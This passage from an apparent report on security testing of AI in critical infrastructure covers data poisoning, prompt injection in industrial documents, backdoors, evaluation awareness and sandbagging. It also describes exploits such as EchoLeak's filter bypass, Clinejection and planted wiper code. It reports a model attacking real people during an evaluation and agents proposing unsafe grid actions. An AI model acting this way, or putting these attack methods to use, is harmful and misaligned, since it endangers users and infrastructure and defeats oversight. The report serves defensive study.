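| One-class SVM | Position outside a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | Poor fit with the main patterns in the data | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histogram-based score | Rare values of individual measurements | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
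| Cluster-based outlier factor | Distance from large groups of examples | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Random splits quickly separate it from other data | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from the centre of typical data | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

Four of the five best detectors on clean data also had the largest drops in performance when attack readings were mixed into their training data. Randomly chosen attack readings did the most damage. When they equalled 1% of the training data, F1 fell from 0.876 to about 0.40 for the local outlier factor, from 0.874 to 0.31 for angle-based detection, from 0.848 to 0.34 for k-nearest neighbours and from 0.881 to 0.44 for the LSTM autoencoder. The first three each missed about 70% or more of attack readings in at least one test, compared with 14% to 23% after clean training. Their lowest F1 scores were 0.20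 to 0.22, and flagging every reading would have scored 0.22 on this data.

Clean accuracy did not predict robustness because clean accuracy depends on how well a detector separates attacks from normal operation when all its training examples are correct, while robustness depends on how much a few wrong examples can change what it treats as normal. The k-nearest-neighbours detector, for instance, judges a reading by its distance to the fifth-closest training example, so five mislabelled records of an attack can make a similar attack look normal. PCA is harder to mislead this way because it summarises the main patterns in the entire dataset, which a few bad records barely change. The sensitivity to small local differences that helps a detector recognise attacks in clean data may also make it easy to mislead.

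The isolation forest was the most stable detector, with no loss of F1 under contamination, but it missed 42% of attack readings even on clean data. Ozbek and colleagues consider PCA and the one-class SVM the best compromise in their tests. PCA's F1 is 0.06 lower than the local outlier factor's on clean data, but PCA avoids most of the 0.66 drop that the local outlier factor can suffer under the worst contamination. PCA therefore has the higher average F1 if the chance of that contamination is above about 10%. An operator with good reason to trust its records might still prefer the local outlier factor, which misses less than half as many attack readings as PCA when the data is clean.

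The experiment may exaggerate the damage. For all detectors except the LSTM autoencoder, the researchers split the readings at random, so readings taken moments apart could end up in both the training and the test data. A detector may therefore have learned that an attack was normal and then been tested on almost the same moment of that attack. The corruption might do less to hide a new kind of attack.

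Other features of the experiment may understate the harm from corrupted training data, because the attackers did not tailor the data to each detector and the researchers set the alarm thresholds with clean, correctly labelled data, which a real utility with a compromised archive might not have. Random noise did little harm, but the researchers tried it at only one strength. They also used a single dataset and did not measure time to detection. The experiment is good evidence that an operator should test a detector with corrupted training data before buying it, but weaker evidence about which detector to buy.

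### Planting instructions in industrial documents

In office work, language models can turn suppliers' documents and employees' notes into standard forms. Someone who can edit those documents may try prompt injection, which means adding text that the model will follow as instructions. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested this attack in 3,000 trials, and it succeeded in 1,953 of them (65.1%).

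The six tasks came from industry in general. The one closest to a utility's daily work was writing maintenance orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes, where 64.0% of attacks succeeded. The success rate was also 64.0% for summaries of chemical hazards, 70.4% for quality-control reports and for standardised product records, 62.8% for comparing suppliers' offers with requirements, and 59.0% for customs classification.

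The model mattered much more than the task. Attacks succeeded in 89.7% of trials with Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% with Llama-3.1-8B, 83.8% with Mistral-7B, 55.8% with GPT-4o and 10.7% with a Claude Sonnet model. (The paper lists the Claude version as 4.6 in its list of models but as 5 in its results.) The headline figure of 65.1% is the average of these five rates, so it depends heavily on the choice of models. Three of the five are small models that anyone can download, and all except Claude date from 2024 or earlier, so the average is a poor estimate for a product built on a leading model of late 2026. It may be more relevant to an operator that runs a small model on its own computers to keep plant data on site.

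Watson and colleagues also found that success depended on the attacker's aim. They tried to make the models ignore their task, leave out information, insert false information, break the required format or leak data. Inserting false information worked best in every task, with success rates from 74% for comparing suppliers' offers to 97% for maintenance orders. It succeeded in every trial with GPT-4o and in 45% of trials with Claude, which resisted the other four kinds of attack at least 95% of the time. The researchers suggest that a request to correct a fact resembles ordinary use, so it is harder to recognise as an attack than an order to disregard earlier instructions.

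An operator that looked only at Claude's overall rate of 10.7% would underestimate the attack most likely to put a wrong pressure limit into a maintenance order. For a plant, a separate rate for each harmful result is more useful than an average. Attacks worked in 73.2% of trials when the attacker's text was at the end of the request to the model and in 57.0% when it was inside a document. The lower figure is more relevant to a utility whose own staff write the requests but whose suppliers write the documents.

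Watson and colleagues wrote the documents themselves, with the help of software, and had a program search each output for signs that the attack had worked. They did not check whether the models' answers were otherwise correct, and no one acted on the outputs. In a real plant, a technician might notice an impossible pressure limit, or a second program might compare it with the equipment's specification. The researchers recommend checking outputs against other sources in this way. The success rates therefore measure how often false text gets through the model, which is only the first step towards harm.

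### Following a false forecast to its effects

Two other experiments follow an attack further by measuring what happens when another program plans with manipulated forecasts.

In Chao, Ma and Zhang's *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025), the forecast helps a utility restore power after a blackout. The utility divides a damaged feeder into microgrids, small networks that can run on local sources such as solar panels and batteries, and reconnects customers in stages. At each stage, it needs the forecast to predict how much power they will use. If they use more than planned, the local generators may be unable to increase their output fast enough, and the stage fails.

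The researchers simulated a feeder with 123 buses and four microgrids. They altered a few of the weather values used to forecast demand at seven buses, planned the restoration with the false forecasts, and then checked whether the plan would work with the true demand. They also looked for the smallest number of altered values that would make each plan fail.

| Microgrid | Altered weather values needed for failure | Share of demand left without power |
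|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure found | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 81.0% |

For comparison, the researchers tried a standard attack that altered 72 values. It caused similar failures in microgrids 2 and 4 but none in microgrid 3, so a tester using only this attack would have missed the weakness there.

The worst failure came from an error of only 0.8%. In microgrid 4, the second stage needed 2,844 kilowatts and the plan allowed for 2,822. An error of 21 kilowatts had done no harm in the first stage, when the simulation did not yet limit how fast the balancing generators could change their output. A utility that accepted any forecast within 1% of the microgrid's total demand would have accepted this one. The attack also did not change the order in which the plan reconnected customers, so staff who reviewed that order would have seen nothing unusual.

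Demand forecasts are often wrong by more than 0.8%, particularly after a blackout, when many appliances start at once. Chao and colleagues assumed that forecasts would be accurate without an attack. Their result may therefore be due as much to the simulated microgrid's small reserve as to the attacker's skill, and the same plan might fail even with no attack. Keeping more generating capacity in reserve, as they recommend, would help in both cases. The simulation also leaves out control-room staff, who might notice the failure and try again with fewer customers. The 81% figure describes a failed stage, so it does not measure how long people would be without power.

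*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) found a much milder effect. The researchers simulated a factory that saves money by using more electricity when it expects low prices. An attacker with full knowledge of the price-forecasting model altered its inputs, such as the expected amounts of wind and solar power. The researchers calculated what the factory would have paid at the real German prices of November 2024.

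Without an attack, the factory saved 3.2% of its electricity costs if it had 5% spare production capacity and up to 8.3% if it had 50%. It kept about 90% of these savings when the changes to the data were small enough to be hard to notice, so a factory that saved 8.3% would still save about 7.5%. Much larger changes could eliminate the savings of the most flexible factories, but the researchers considered such changes easy to detect.

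Kortmann and Cramer compared two attacks. The first made the forecast as wrong as possible. The second tried to reverse the day's price pattern, so that expensive hours looked cheap. The first caused forecast errors two to three times as large, but the second cost the factory more money.

For example, suppose electricity will cost €40, €60 and €100 in three successive hours. If an attacker adds €50 to each forecast, the average error is €50, but the first hour still looks cheapest, so the factory keeps the same schedule. If the attacker swaps the forecasts for the first and last hours, the average error is only €40, but the factory now does most of its work in the most expensive hour.

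In the restoration experiment a tiny error left most customers without power, while in this one a large error did almost no harm. The operator therefore most needs to know how an error would affect the decisions that depend on the forecast, and a vendor that reports only its model's forecast error under attack leaves this out.

The factory experiment has limits too. The researchers decided for themselves which changes would be hard to notice, and the experiment covers only one month and one factory's electricity bill. If hundreds of factories used the same false forecast, they might all increase their demand in the same hour and strain the grid, which would not show up on any of their bills.

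### Assuming that the AI is compromised

Both forecasting experiments assume that the attacker can alter the data, and they measure the resulting damage. Operators can apply the same idea to any AI system. Testers replace the model's output with the most harmful commands it has permission to give and run them through a simulation of the plant, so they don't need to find a way to fool the model. The result stays valid until the plant or the AI's permissions change, even if someone invents a new way to attack the model.

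Suppose an AI system controls 50 batteries that each supply 2 megawatts to a grid, and the grid has 60 megawatts in reserve. A compromised system could switch off all the batteries at once and remove 100 megawatts, more than the reserve can cover. If equipment outside the AI's control limited it to switching off 25 batteries at a time, the loss would be 50 megawatts, which the reserve could cover. The equipment would also have to block further switching until staff had restored the reserve.

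These tests treat every system as if an attacker already controlled it, so critics often call them too pessimistic. An operator that considered only the worst case might reject AI that is useful and hard to attack. But the tests can also support adoption. Kortmann and Cramer's results, for example, show that flexible production still pays under an attack that staff might overlook. Where the worst case is severe, the operator can compare the cost of limiting the AI's permissions with the AI's expected benefit. It still needs tests of the model to judge how often those limits would be needed.

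Operators also need to test the limits. In *FLARE*, a separate program checked the agents' proposals with a detailed calculation of power flows before carrying them out. It rejected 15,706 proposals, of which 15,142 would have been unsafe and 8,165 would have overheated equipment. The agents made these dangerous proposals without any attacker's instructions, so an operator would need such a check even if nobody attacked the system.

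A safety check on an AI agent can fail if it relies on the same information as the agent. If a false reading makes an overloaded power line look half empty, the agent may propose sending more power through it and the check may approve. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) reviews earlier work on language-model agents for power systems and finds that none of it corrupts the evidence that both the agent and its safety check use. That work includes severe tests such as NRT-Bench, in which testers manipulated teams of language models in a simulated nuclear control room over several exchanges until they lost critical safety functions. To find out whether a check that blocks every dangerous proposal when the readings are correct would also do so when they are false, testers have to corrupt the readings that the check itself uses, or give it a second set of sensors that the attacker cannot reach.

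## What can pre-release testing not show about later attacks?

A pre-release test covers a limited number of attacks on one version of a system at one time. Real attackers may make more attempts, learn from their failures, trigger a hidden flaw that the testers did not, or arrive years later with better tools. The system they attack may also differ from the one that was tested. How far an operator can trust a good result depends on which of these gaps apply to its AI. For example, a language model can detect signs that it is being tested, but a small model that forecasts electricity demand cannot.

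### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers attack an AI system n times and never succeed. The attack success rate in the test is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If every attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent (the outcome of one does not affect the others), the probability that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. Statisticians commonly look for the value of p at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

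(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so n × p is about 3 and:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The rule of three states that after n attempts without a success, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, a test with no successes would occur less than 5% of the time. For 300 attempts, the bound is about 1%. The approximation is rougher for very short tests. After ten attempts without a success, the rule gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%.

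Even with a bound of 1%, an attacker who keeps trying may eventually succeed. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. A test of 300 attempts would then find no successful attacks 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.74), while an attacker who makes 2,000 attempts would succeed at least once 86% of the time (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.86). The table shows how many attempts a test with no successful attacks would need to include to give adequate assurance against that attacker.

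| Clean attempts in the test | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance that 2,000 attempts succeed at least once at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 86% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 18% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 2% |

To keep the figure in the last column down to 5%, testers need about 58 times as many clean attempts as the attacker will make, or roughly 117,000 in this case. That is easy with a small model that answers in milliseconds, but it would take one test machine 81 days with an agent that needs a minute for each run. Published experiments are usually much smaller. In their study of planted instructions, Watson and colleagues made 3,000 attempts on five models, or about 600 on each, so even for a model that had resisted every attempt, the true attack success rate could have been 0.5%.

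The rule also assumes that attempts are independent, which is often untrue in testing. If testers write 30 attacks and try each one in ten wordings, they make 300 attempts. But if the wording rarely changes the outcome, those 300 attempts provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the upper bound is close to 10%.

The assumption that attempts are independent fails more seriously when attackers learn from their failures. A failed attempt may reveal which requests the system blocks or how far a reading can deviate before an alarm sounds. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and each failure raises the next attempt's chance by another 1 in 1,000. This attacker has a 73% chance of succeeding within 50 attempts, compared with 5% for one who learns nothing. Once a method works, others can copy it, and their first attempt may succeed at another utility that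 uses the same product.

Attackers can also learn where the utility cannot see them, by practising on a product that is for sale or a model that is free to download. Thapa and colleagues add that people who can only send queries to a model may be able to build a working copy from its answers and study that. An operator that locks out users after 20 suspicious requests limits the attempts on its own system, but it cannot limit how much attackers practise elsewhere.

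The rule of three is most reliable for accidental errors, such as those from a broken sensor, because attackers learn from failed attempts. Against attackers, a short test is better at finding common flaws than at ruling out rare ones. If a flaw can be exploited in at least 1 of every 100 attempts, 300 independent attempts will reveal it 95% of the time.

### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker studies a particular defence and changes the attack to get around it. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports earlier research in which most of twelve published defences for language models failed once attackers adapted to them. A defence can score well on a fixed set of attacks because its developers had similar attacks in mind when they built it.

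Damianakis and Psounis also point out that a test overstates robustness if it omits the most effective kind of attack. Suppose a product stops 99% of attacks of four kinds and only 40% of a fifth. A test with just the first four would show an attack success rate of 1%. Adding the fifth in equal numbers would raise the average to 12.8%, but an attacker who discovered the weakness would succeed 60% of the time. An operator should therefore ask a vendor for the worst result as well as the average, and for a list of what the testers did not try.

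Attackers may also combine methods that testers examined separately. Thapa and colleagues note that researchers usually measure robustness against one manipulation at a time, while an attack on infrastructure might combine poisoned data, a prompt injection, a dishonest employee and tampering with the physical process. For example, a maintenance assistant might reject a false manual because the sensor readings contradict it, and reject false readings because they contradict the manual. It would pass both tests but fail if an attacker changed the manual and the readings to agree with each other.

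Testers who adapt can still measure how much work an attack takes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found a way around the safety rules of every system it tested. But the time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around the rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025. AISI called this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

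An increase of that size would turn ten minutes into almost seven hours, enough to discourage a casual intruder but not a foreign intelligence service with months to spend. The increase also concerned safeguards against misuse by the model's own users, so it does not show how long a utility's maintenance assistant would withstand a false manual. A vendor can still use the same method by having skilled testers attack the product until they succeed or run out of time, then reporting how long they worked and what access they had. "No success in 40 hours" is more useful than "secure", and a customer can compare it with the same figure for another product.

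### Backdoors that the test data does not trigger

More persistent testing would not necessarily uncover a backdoor. Thapa and colleagues warn that a backdoored model can pass standard validation if the test data doesn't contain the trigger. Possible targets include anomaly detectors and intrusion detection systems, which operators rely on to detect other attacks.

Testing on ordinary readings is unlikely to find a hidden trigger by chance. As a rough calculation, suppose a water-plant detector ignores an attack whenever five particular measurements, out of the 44 it reads, each fall within a particular hundredth of their range. If the measurements varied evenly and independently, one in 10 billion (100⁵) ordinary readings would meet all five conditions, so a test with a million readings would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the trigger. Real measurements tend to move together, so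 the actual odds would differ, but an attacker can choose a combination that normal operation almost never produces.

A systematic search would also be impractical, even if the testers had guessed that the trigger involved five measurements. There are about 1.1 million ways to choose five measurements out of 44, and each choice has 10 billion combinations of values. At a million tests a second, the search would take more than 300 years.

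The rule of three still holds here, but it only limits how often ordinary readings set off a backdoor. After a million clean readings, that limit is about 3 in a million. It doesn't measure the danger, because the attacker decides when the trigger appears. Agreement among customers adds little for the same reason. If a model had a backdoor, 50 utilities could each test it on their own normal records and all miss the same trigger.

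Developers can measure how good their inspections are by planting backdoors in copies of a model and counting how many the inspectors find. If they find 19 out of 20, the inspection offers some protection against that kind of backdoor, but a more inventive attacker might use a different kind. The operator can also check where a model and its training data came from, which limits how many people could have tampered with it. But a model that did come from the vendor can still have a backdoor if someone poisoned the vendor's training data.

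### When the installed system differs from the tested one

Even a thorough test may examine a system that no operator will run. Thapa and colleagues compared common assumptions in AI security research with the conditions under which infrastructure operates. The table lists some of the differences, with an example of how each could affect a test result.

| Common assumption in research | Condition at the operator | Possible effect on a test result |
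|---|---|---|
| Testers can repeat experiments offline | The plant runs continuously and offers few opportunities for tests | The operator sees only a small sample of possible failures |
| Suitable data is available | Old equipment lacks standard data formats, and office and plant records do not match | Missing or delayed readings make the model less accurate |
| Testers can inspect the model and its components | The vendor controls the model, and contracts may forbid a deep investigation | The operator cannot find out why a test failed |
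| The system has clear boundaries | It shares AI components and data with other systems | The test misses failures that start or end elsewhere |
| A person oversees the AI | Staff must judge fast, opaque recommendations under pressure | The test counts on corrections that nobody makes |

Old equipment can change the data an AI system receives during an attack. Suppose a vendor tests a detector on pressure readings taken every second, and the detector catches a manipulation that lasts ten seconds. At the customer's plant, a 20-year-old controller sends one reading every 30 seconds. Most ten-second manipulations would fall between two readings, so the detector would miss them. Testers could discover this with a recording from the plant, but they would have to know to ask for one.

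Short testing windows limit the sample size. Suppose a plant can release a production line for tests twice a year, for four hours each time. If each attempted attack takes ten minutes, including the time to return the equipment to a safe state, staff can make 48 attempts a year. Even if all 48 failed, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 6%. Some attacks are also too dangerous to try on real equipment at any time, so the 48 attempts would not include the attacks that matter most.

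Timing requirements can even force the operator to install a different design from the one tested. Thapa and colleagues cite work on infrastructure that has to respond in under half a second. That work recommends fast fixed rules, with a language model for selected cases only. Suppose a language model caught 95% of malicious messages when it examined every message in a laboratory. If the installed version has time to examine only a fifth of messages, chosen without regard to content, it will catch 19% of the malicious ones. Good rules for choosing which messages to examine would raise that figure, but those rules would also need testing.

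Closed products make such differences harder to notice. Vendors may not disclose which model an AI feature uses or how it handles data, so an operator may not know whether the version it bought is the one in a test report. A model's name does not reliably identify its version. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI tested a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, about a month after the model's launch. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version completed a simulated cyberattack exercise that no model had finished before. That exercise measured hacking skill, but an update can also make a model more or less resistant to attack.

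If a vendor changes its model every month and a full assessment takes six weeks, the results will always describe a version that is no longer in use. A shorter, fixed set of tests can at least show whether an update has made something worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar practice. When the company finds a way a model fails, it often builds a fixed set of tasks around that failure and repeats them on later models. An operator can build similar tests around its own pumps, documents and past incidents, and repeat them after each update, provided the vendor tells it when the model changes.

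### Models that suspect a test

A language model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Invented data, inconsistent responses from software tools, or an obstacle that seems designed to provoke misbehaviour can reveal the test. OpenAI has found that more capable models detect such signs more easily, so newer models may detect a test that earlier ones did not.

AISI published new evidence in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on December 2, 2026. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). The institute's testers therefore could not assume that the model believed it was doing ordinary work. But a model can consider whether it is being tested and decide that it isn't, or decide that it is and still behave as it otherwise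 would.

Anthropic tries to measure the influence of such suspicions by examining the model's internal activity. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to affect a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about how those choices changed. A model that became more careful in all those cases would get the same score as one that became more reckless.

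How much an agent changes its behaviour when it suspects a test matters more than how often it suspects one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent takes a forbidden action in 10% of runs when it believes the situation is real and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs and 10% of real ones, testers will measure a rate of about 1.4%, but the rate in real use will be 9.1%, nearly seven times as high. If suspicion did not affect its behaviour, both rates would be 10%, however often it suspected a test.

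Models can, surprisingly, do worse in a test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether they respect warnings with behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records of real programming work. Every model's success rate was lower in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

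The difference seems to have come from what the models thought was being tested. When they correctly guessed that the aim was to respect the warning, they did so in 61.3% of attempts. When they thought the aim was to resist a prompt injection, they respected the warning in only 22.8%. A likely explanation is that they mistook a genuine warning for a trick. An agent that made this mistake in a control room could ignore a real instruction to stop. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models are too few to establish a general pattern, but the study shows that suspicion can make a model look worse than it is.

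Bad behaviour in a test is still evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said real people would suffer. Operators should therefore not accept "the model knew it was only a test" as a sufficient explanation for a dangerous command.

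Good behaviour is harder to interpret, particularly because models do not always write down their suspicions that they are being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. The company also thinks a model could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, in a test of dangerous abilities. Testers have to allow for this, but a high rate of suspicion alone does not show that a model has sandbagged.

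More realistic tests can narrow the gap between an agent's behaviour in testing and in real work. A utility could give the agent archived alarms and genuine maintenance requests, which would contain fewer of the oddities that reveal invented data. OpenAI cautions that a model may still recognise a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools respond inconsistently. The utility would still have to compare the results with the agent's behaviour in real work to learn whether the remaining artificiality had affected them. None of this applies to the small predictive models in most plants, which have no concept of a test and process recorded readings the same way as live ones.

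### Test results that go out of date

A system can become easier to attack even if nobody changes it. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the letter named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, because AI makes sophisticated methods cheaper and easier to obtain. The letter was a prediction, and some signatories sell the AI or the defences against such attacks. By the end of November, however, CISA was warning about intruders already using AI-driven tools against critical infrastructure.

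Many threat models assume that few attackers understand industrial equipment. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested what five language models know and can do in this field, using 81 cybersecurity tasks involving digital substations, where networked devices protect and control the equipment that routes electricity. Overall scores ranged from 43.3% for the smallest model, GPT-5 nano, to 86.4% for GPT-5.1. Qwen3.5, which anyone can download, scored 76.6%.

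Developers have since replaced these models with more capable ones, so the scores probably understate what is possible at the end of 2026. The scores do not measure the chance of a successful attack on a real substation, which has other protections and staff who may notice an intruder. But an assessment that dismissed certain attacks because hardly anyone had the necessary knowledge now needs to be reviewed, even if its measurements were accurate.

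How soon to repeat a test also depends on how fast models improve. Shah reports that, by AISI's measure, models' performance on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, AISI had estimated 8 months. An operator that considered a yearly retest adequate at the older rate was accepting about 2.8-fold growth between tests, which would take only about seven months at the newer rate. AISI was unsure whether the faster pace would last, so a fixed schedule based on either estimate could be wrong. AISI also limited how much text the models could process in each task, which makes models easier to compare but understates what they can do with more text.

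Security assumptions can fail even more abruptly. Operators use cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption and digital signatures, to check that sensor readings and model updates come from the right source and that nobody has altered them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. The company also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither finding affected systems in use at the time.

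In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. Even so, the companies now plan to move their own systems to new cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

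According to the statement, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Earlier testers who assumed that nobody could break the affected cryptographic methods were therefore wrong, but they had no practical way to know it. The companies have not named the algorithms, so an operator cannot yet tell from the statement which of its devices are affected. Replacing cryptography in a cloud service may take months. A controller in a remote pumping station may need a maintenance visit, or a replacement if its maker no longer supplies updates.

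Testers can keep a result useful for longer by recording the assumptions behind it. A report might state that the attacker cannot forge a signed update, has no copy of the model and does not know the plant's communication protocols. If new information casts doubt on one of these assumptions, the operator can repeat only the tests that depended on it. Rerunning every test on a fixed date instead wastes effort on results that still hold and may catch outdated ones too late.

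### What the tests remain good for

Choosing between products requires less evidence than proving that one of them is secure. If 12 of 300 attacks succeed against one product and 30 of the same 300 succeed against another, the success rates are 4% and 10%. A standard calculation that treats the two sets of results as separate samples puts the true difference between about 2 and 10 percentage points. The test cannot rule out a rare flaw in either product, but it gives the buyer a good reason to prefer the first if its vendor did not train it on the test.

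OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use offers some support for such rankings. The test underestimated how often all six models respected warnings, but models with better scores still tended to do better in production. A buyer could have used the test to choose a model, but not to predict how often that model would ignore a warning. Rankings are less reliable when the products have very different designs. An attack adapted to one product might work much better than the fixed test suggested and fail against its competitor, so it is worth having testers adapt their attacks to each of the leading candidates.

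Tests are also an efficient way to find flaws that experts already know how to look for. Finding these flaws is useful because most attackers don't need to invent a method if an old one still works. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) surveys threats to electricity networks, including false measurements, manipulated demand, compromised firmware, attacks on timing and attacks on machine learning itself. A utility can turn a survey like this into a checklist. A single successful attack proves that a flaw exists, whatever the size of the test, and the developer can then repair it.

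Tests that assume an attacker already controls the AI can establish an upper limit on the damage from a backdoor, a patient intruder or a model that behaved well only because it detected signs of testing. That limit may not hold if it depends on software that accepts signed commands, since a weakness in the cryptography could let an attacker forge them. A physical limit, such as a pipe too narrow to overfill a tank before staff can respond, would hold even if the attacker could forge every message on the network.

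## How have AI systems been exploited after release?

The best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve office software and programming tools, not AI inside a plant. Some were attacks on real customers. In others, researchers found a flaw and showed that it could be exploited, which proves that an attack is possible but not that any criminal has tried it.

### Instructions hidden in emails and bug reports

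Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this information by sending a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities). *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the victim did not have to click on anything. The attack worked if an employee asked Copilot a question and the software retrieved the email while looking for an answer.

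The email got past several safeguards. A Microsoft program screened incoming text for prompt injections, but the researchers worded their instructions as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Copilot then placed confidential data in a web address within its answer. A filter for outside links missed it because the researchers had used a less common way of writing links. The employee's browser opened the address automatically. Another safeguard limited the browser to approved sites, but one of those sites was a Microsoft service that passed the request on to the attacker.

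Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the flaw became public on June 11, and there was no evidence that attackers had used it. Customers could not have protected themselves in the four months before the fix, because they did not know about the flaw and, as far as Ravia knows, no setting would have prevented the attack.

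In June 2026, after Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak, its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reported another critical flaw in Copilot that could let outsiders obtain data. Microsoft had already repaired it and knew of no attacks. The notice is too brief to show whether the flaw resembled EchoLeak.

A prompt injection flaw in Cline, an AI programming tool, probably led to a real attack. On December 21, 2025, Cline's developers set up an AI agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort bug reports posted on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and the agent had permission to run commands. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions in a report's title could make the agent run an attacker's program. The agent could not publish software, but it shared temporary storage with an automated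 process that could. An attacker who tampered with that storage could steal the tokens used for publishing, which are digital keys that give a program access to an account.

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and tried several more times to reach Cline. He got no useful reply, so he published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. But in Cline's *Post-mortem*, Rizwan (2026) admits that staff then deleted the wrong token and left an exposed one active. A management page showed no active tokens, so they thought they had finished. On February 17, someone used the exposed token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. It was available for about eight hours and installed another program without asking. That program was legitimate, and Cline found no malicious code or stolen user data.

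It is not certain that the intruder got in through the AI agent. Khan found signs of tampering with the shared storage from January 31 and considers the agent the most obvious route. The timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* supports his view. On the same day, an account called "glthub-actions", a name easily mistaken for GitHub's own automation, opened and closed a series of test reports.

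### Attacks through the supplier

Attackers can also reach an AI product's users by breaking into the company that makes it. In July 2025, an attacker did this with Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers. Its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code had nearly one million installations, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a token used in building the extension had more access than it needed. The attacker used that token to add malicious code to the extension, and Amazon's automated process included the code in the next release.

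An attacker planted code in Amazon's AI coding assistant that was meant to start the assistant on the user's computer, let it use all its tools without asking, and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. A syntax error prevented the code from running. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the attacker wanted to expose what they called Amazon's AI "security theater".

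Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses public GitHub records to date the events. The attacker planted the code on July 13, Amazon released it on July 17, and a clean version replaced it about 31 hours later. This quick replacement did not remove the tampered version from computers that already had it. On July 23, AWS published a notice telling customers to stop using that version.

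A year later, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed an unrelated flaw in software behind the same assistant. If a programmer opened a malicious project and chose to trust it, commands hidden in the project's settings could run automatically. According to SC Media, AWS learned of the flaw on April 20, 2026, and released a patch on May 12.

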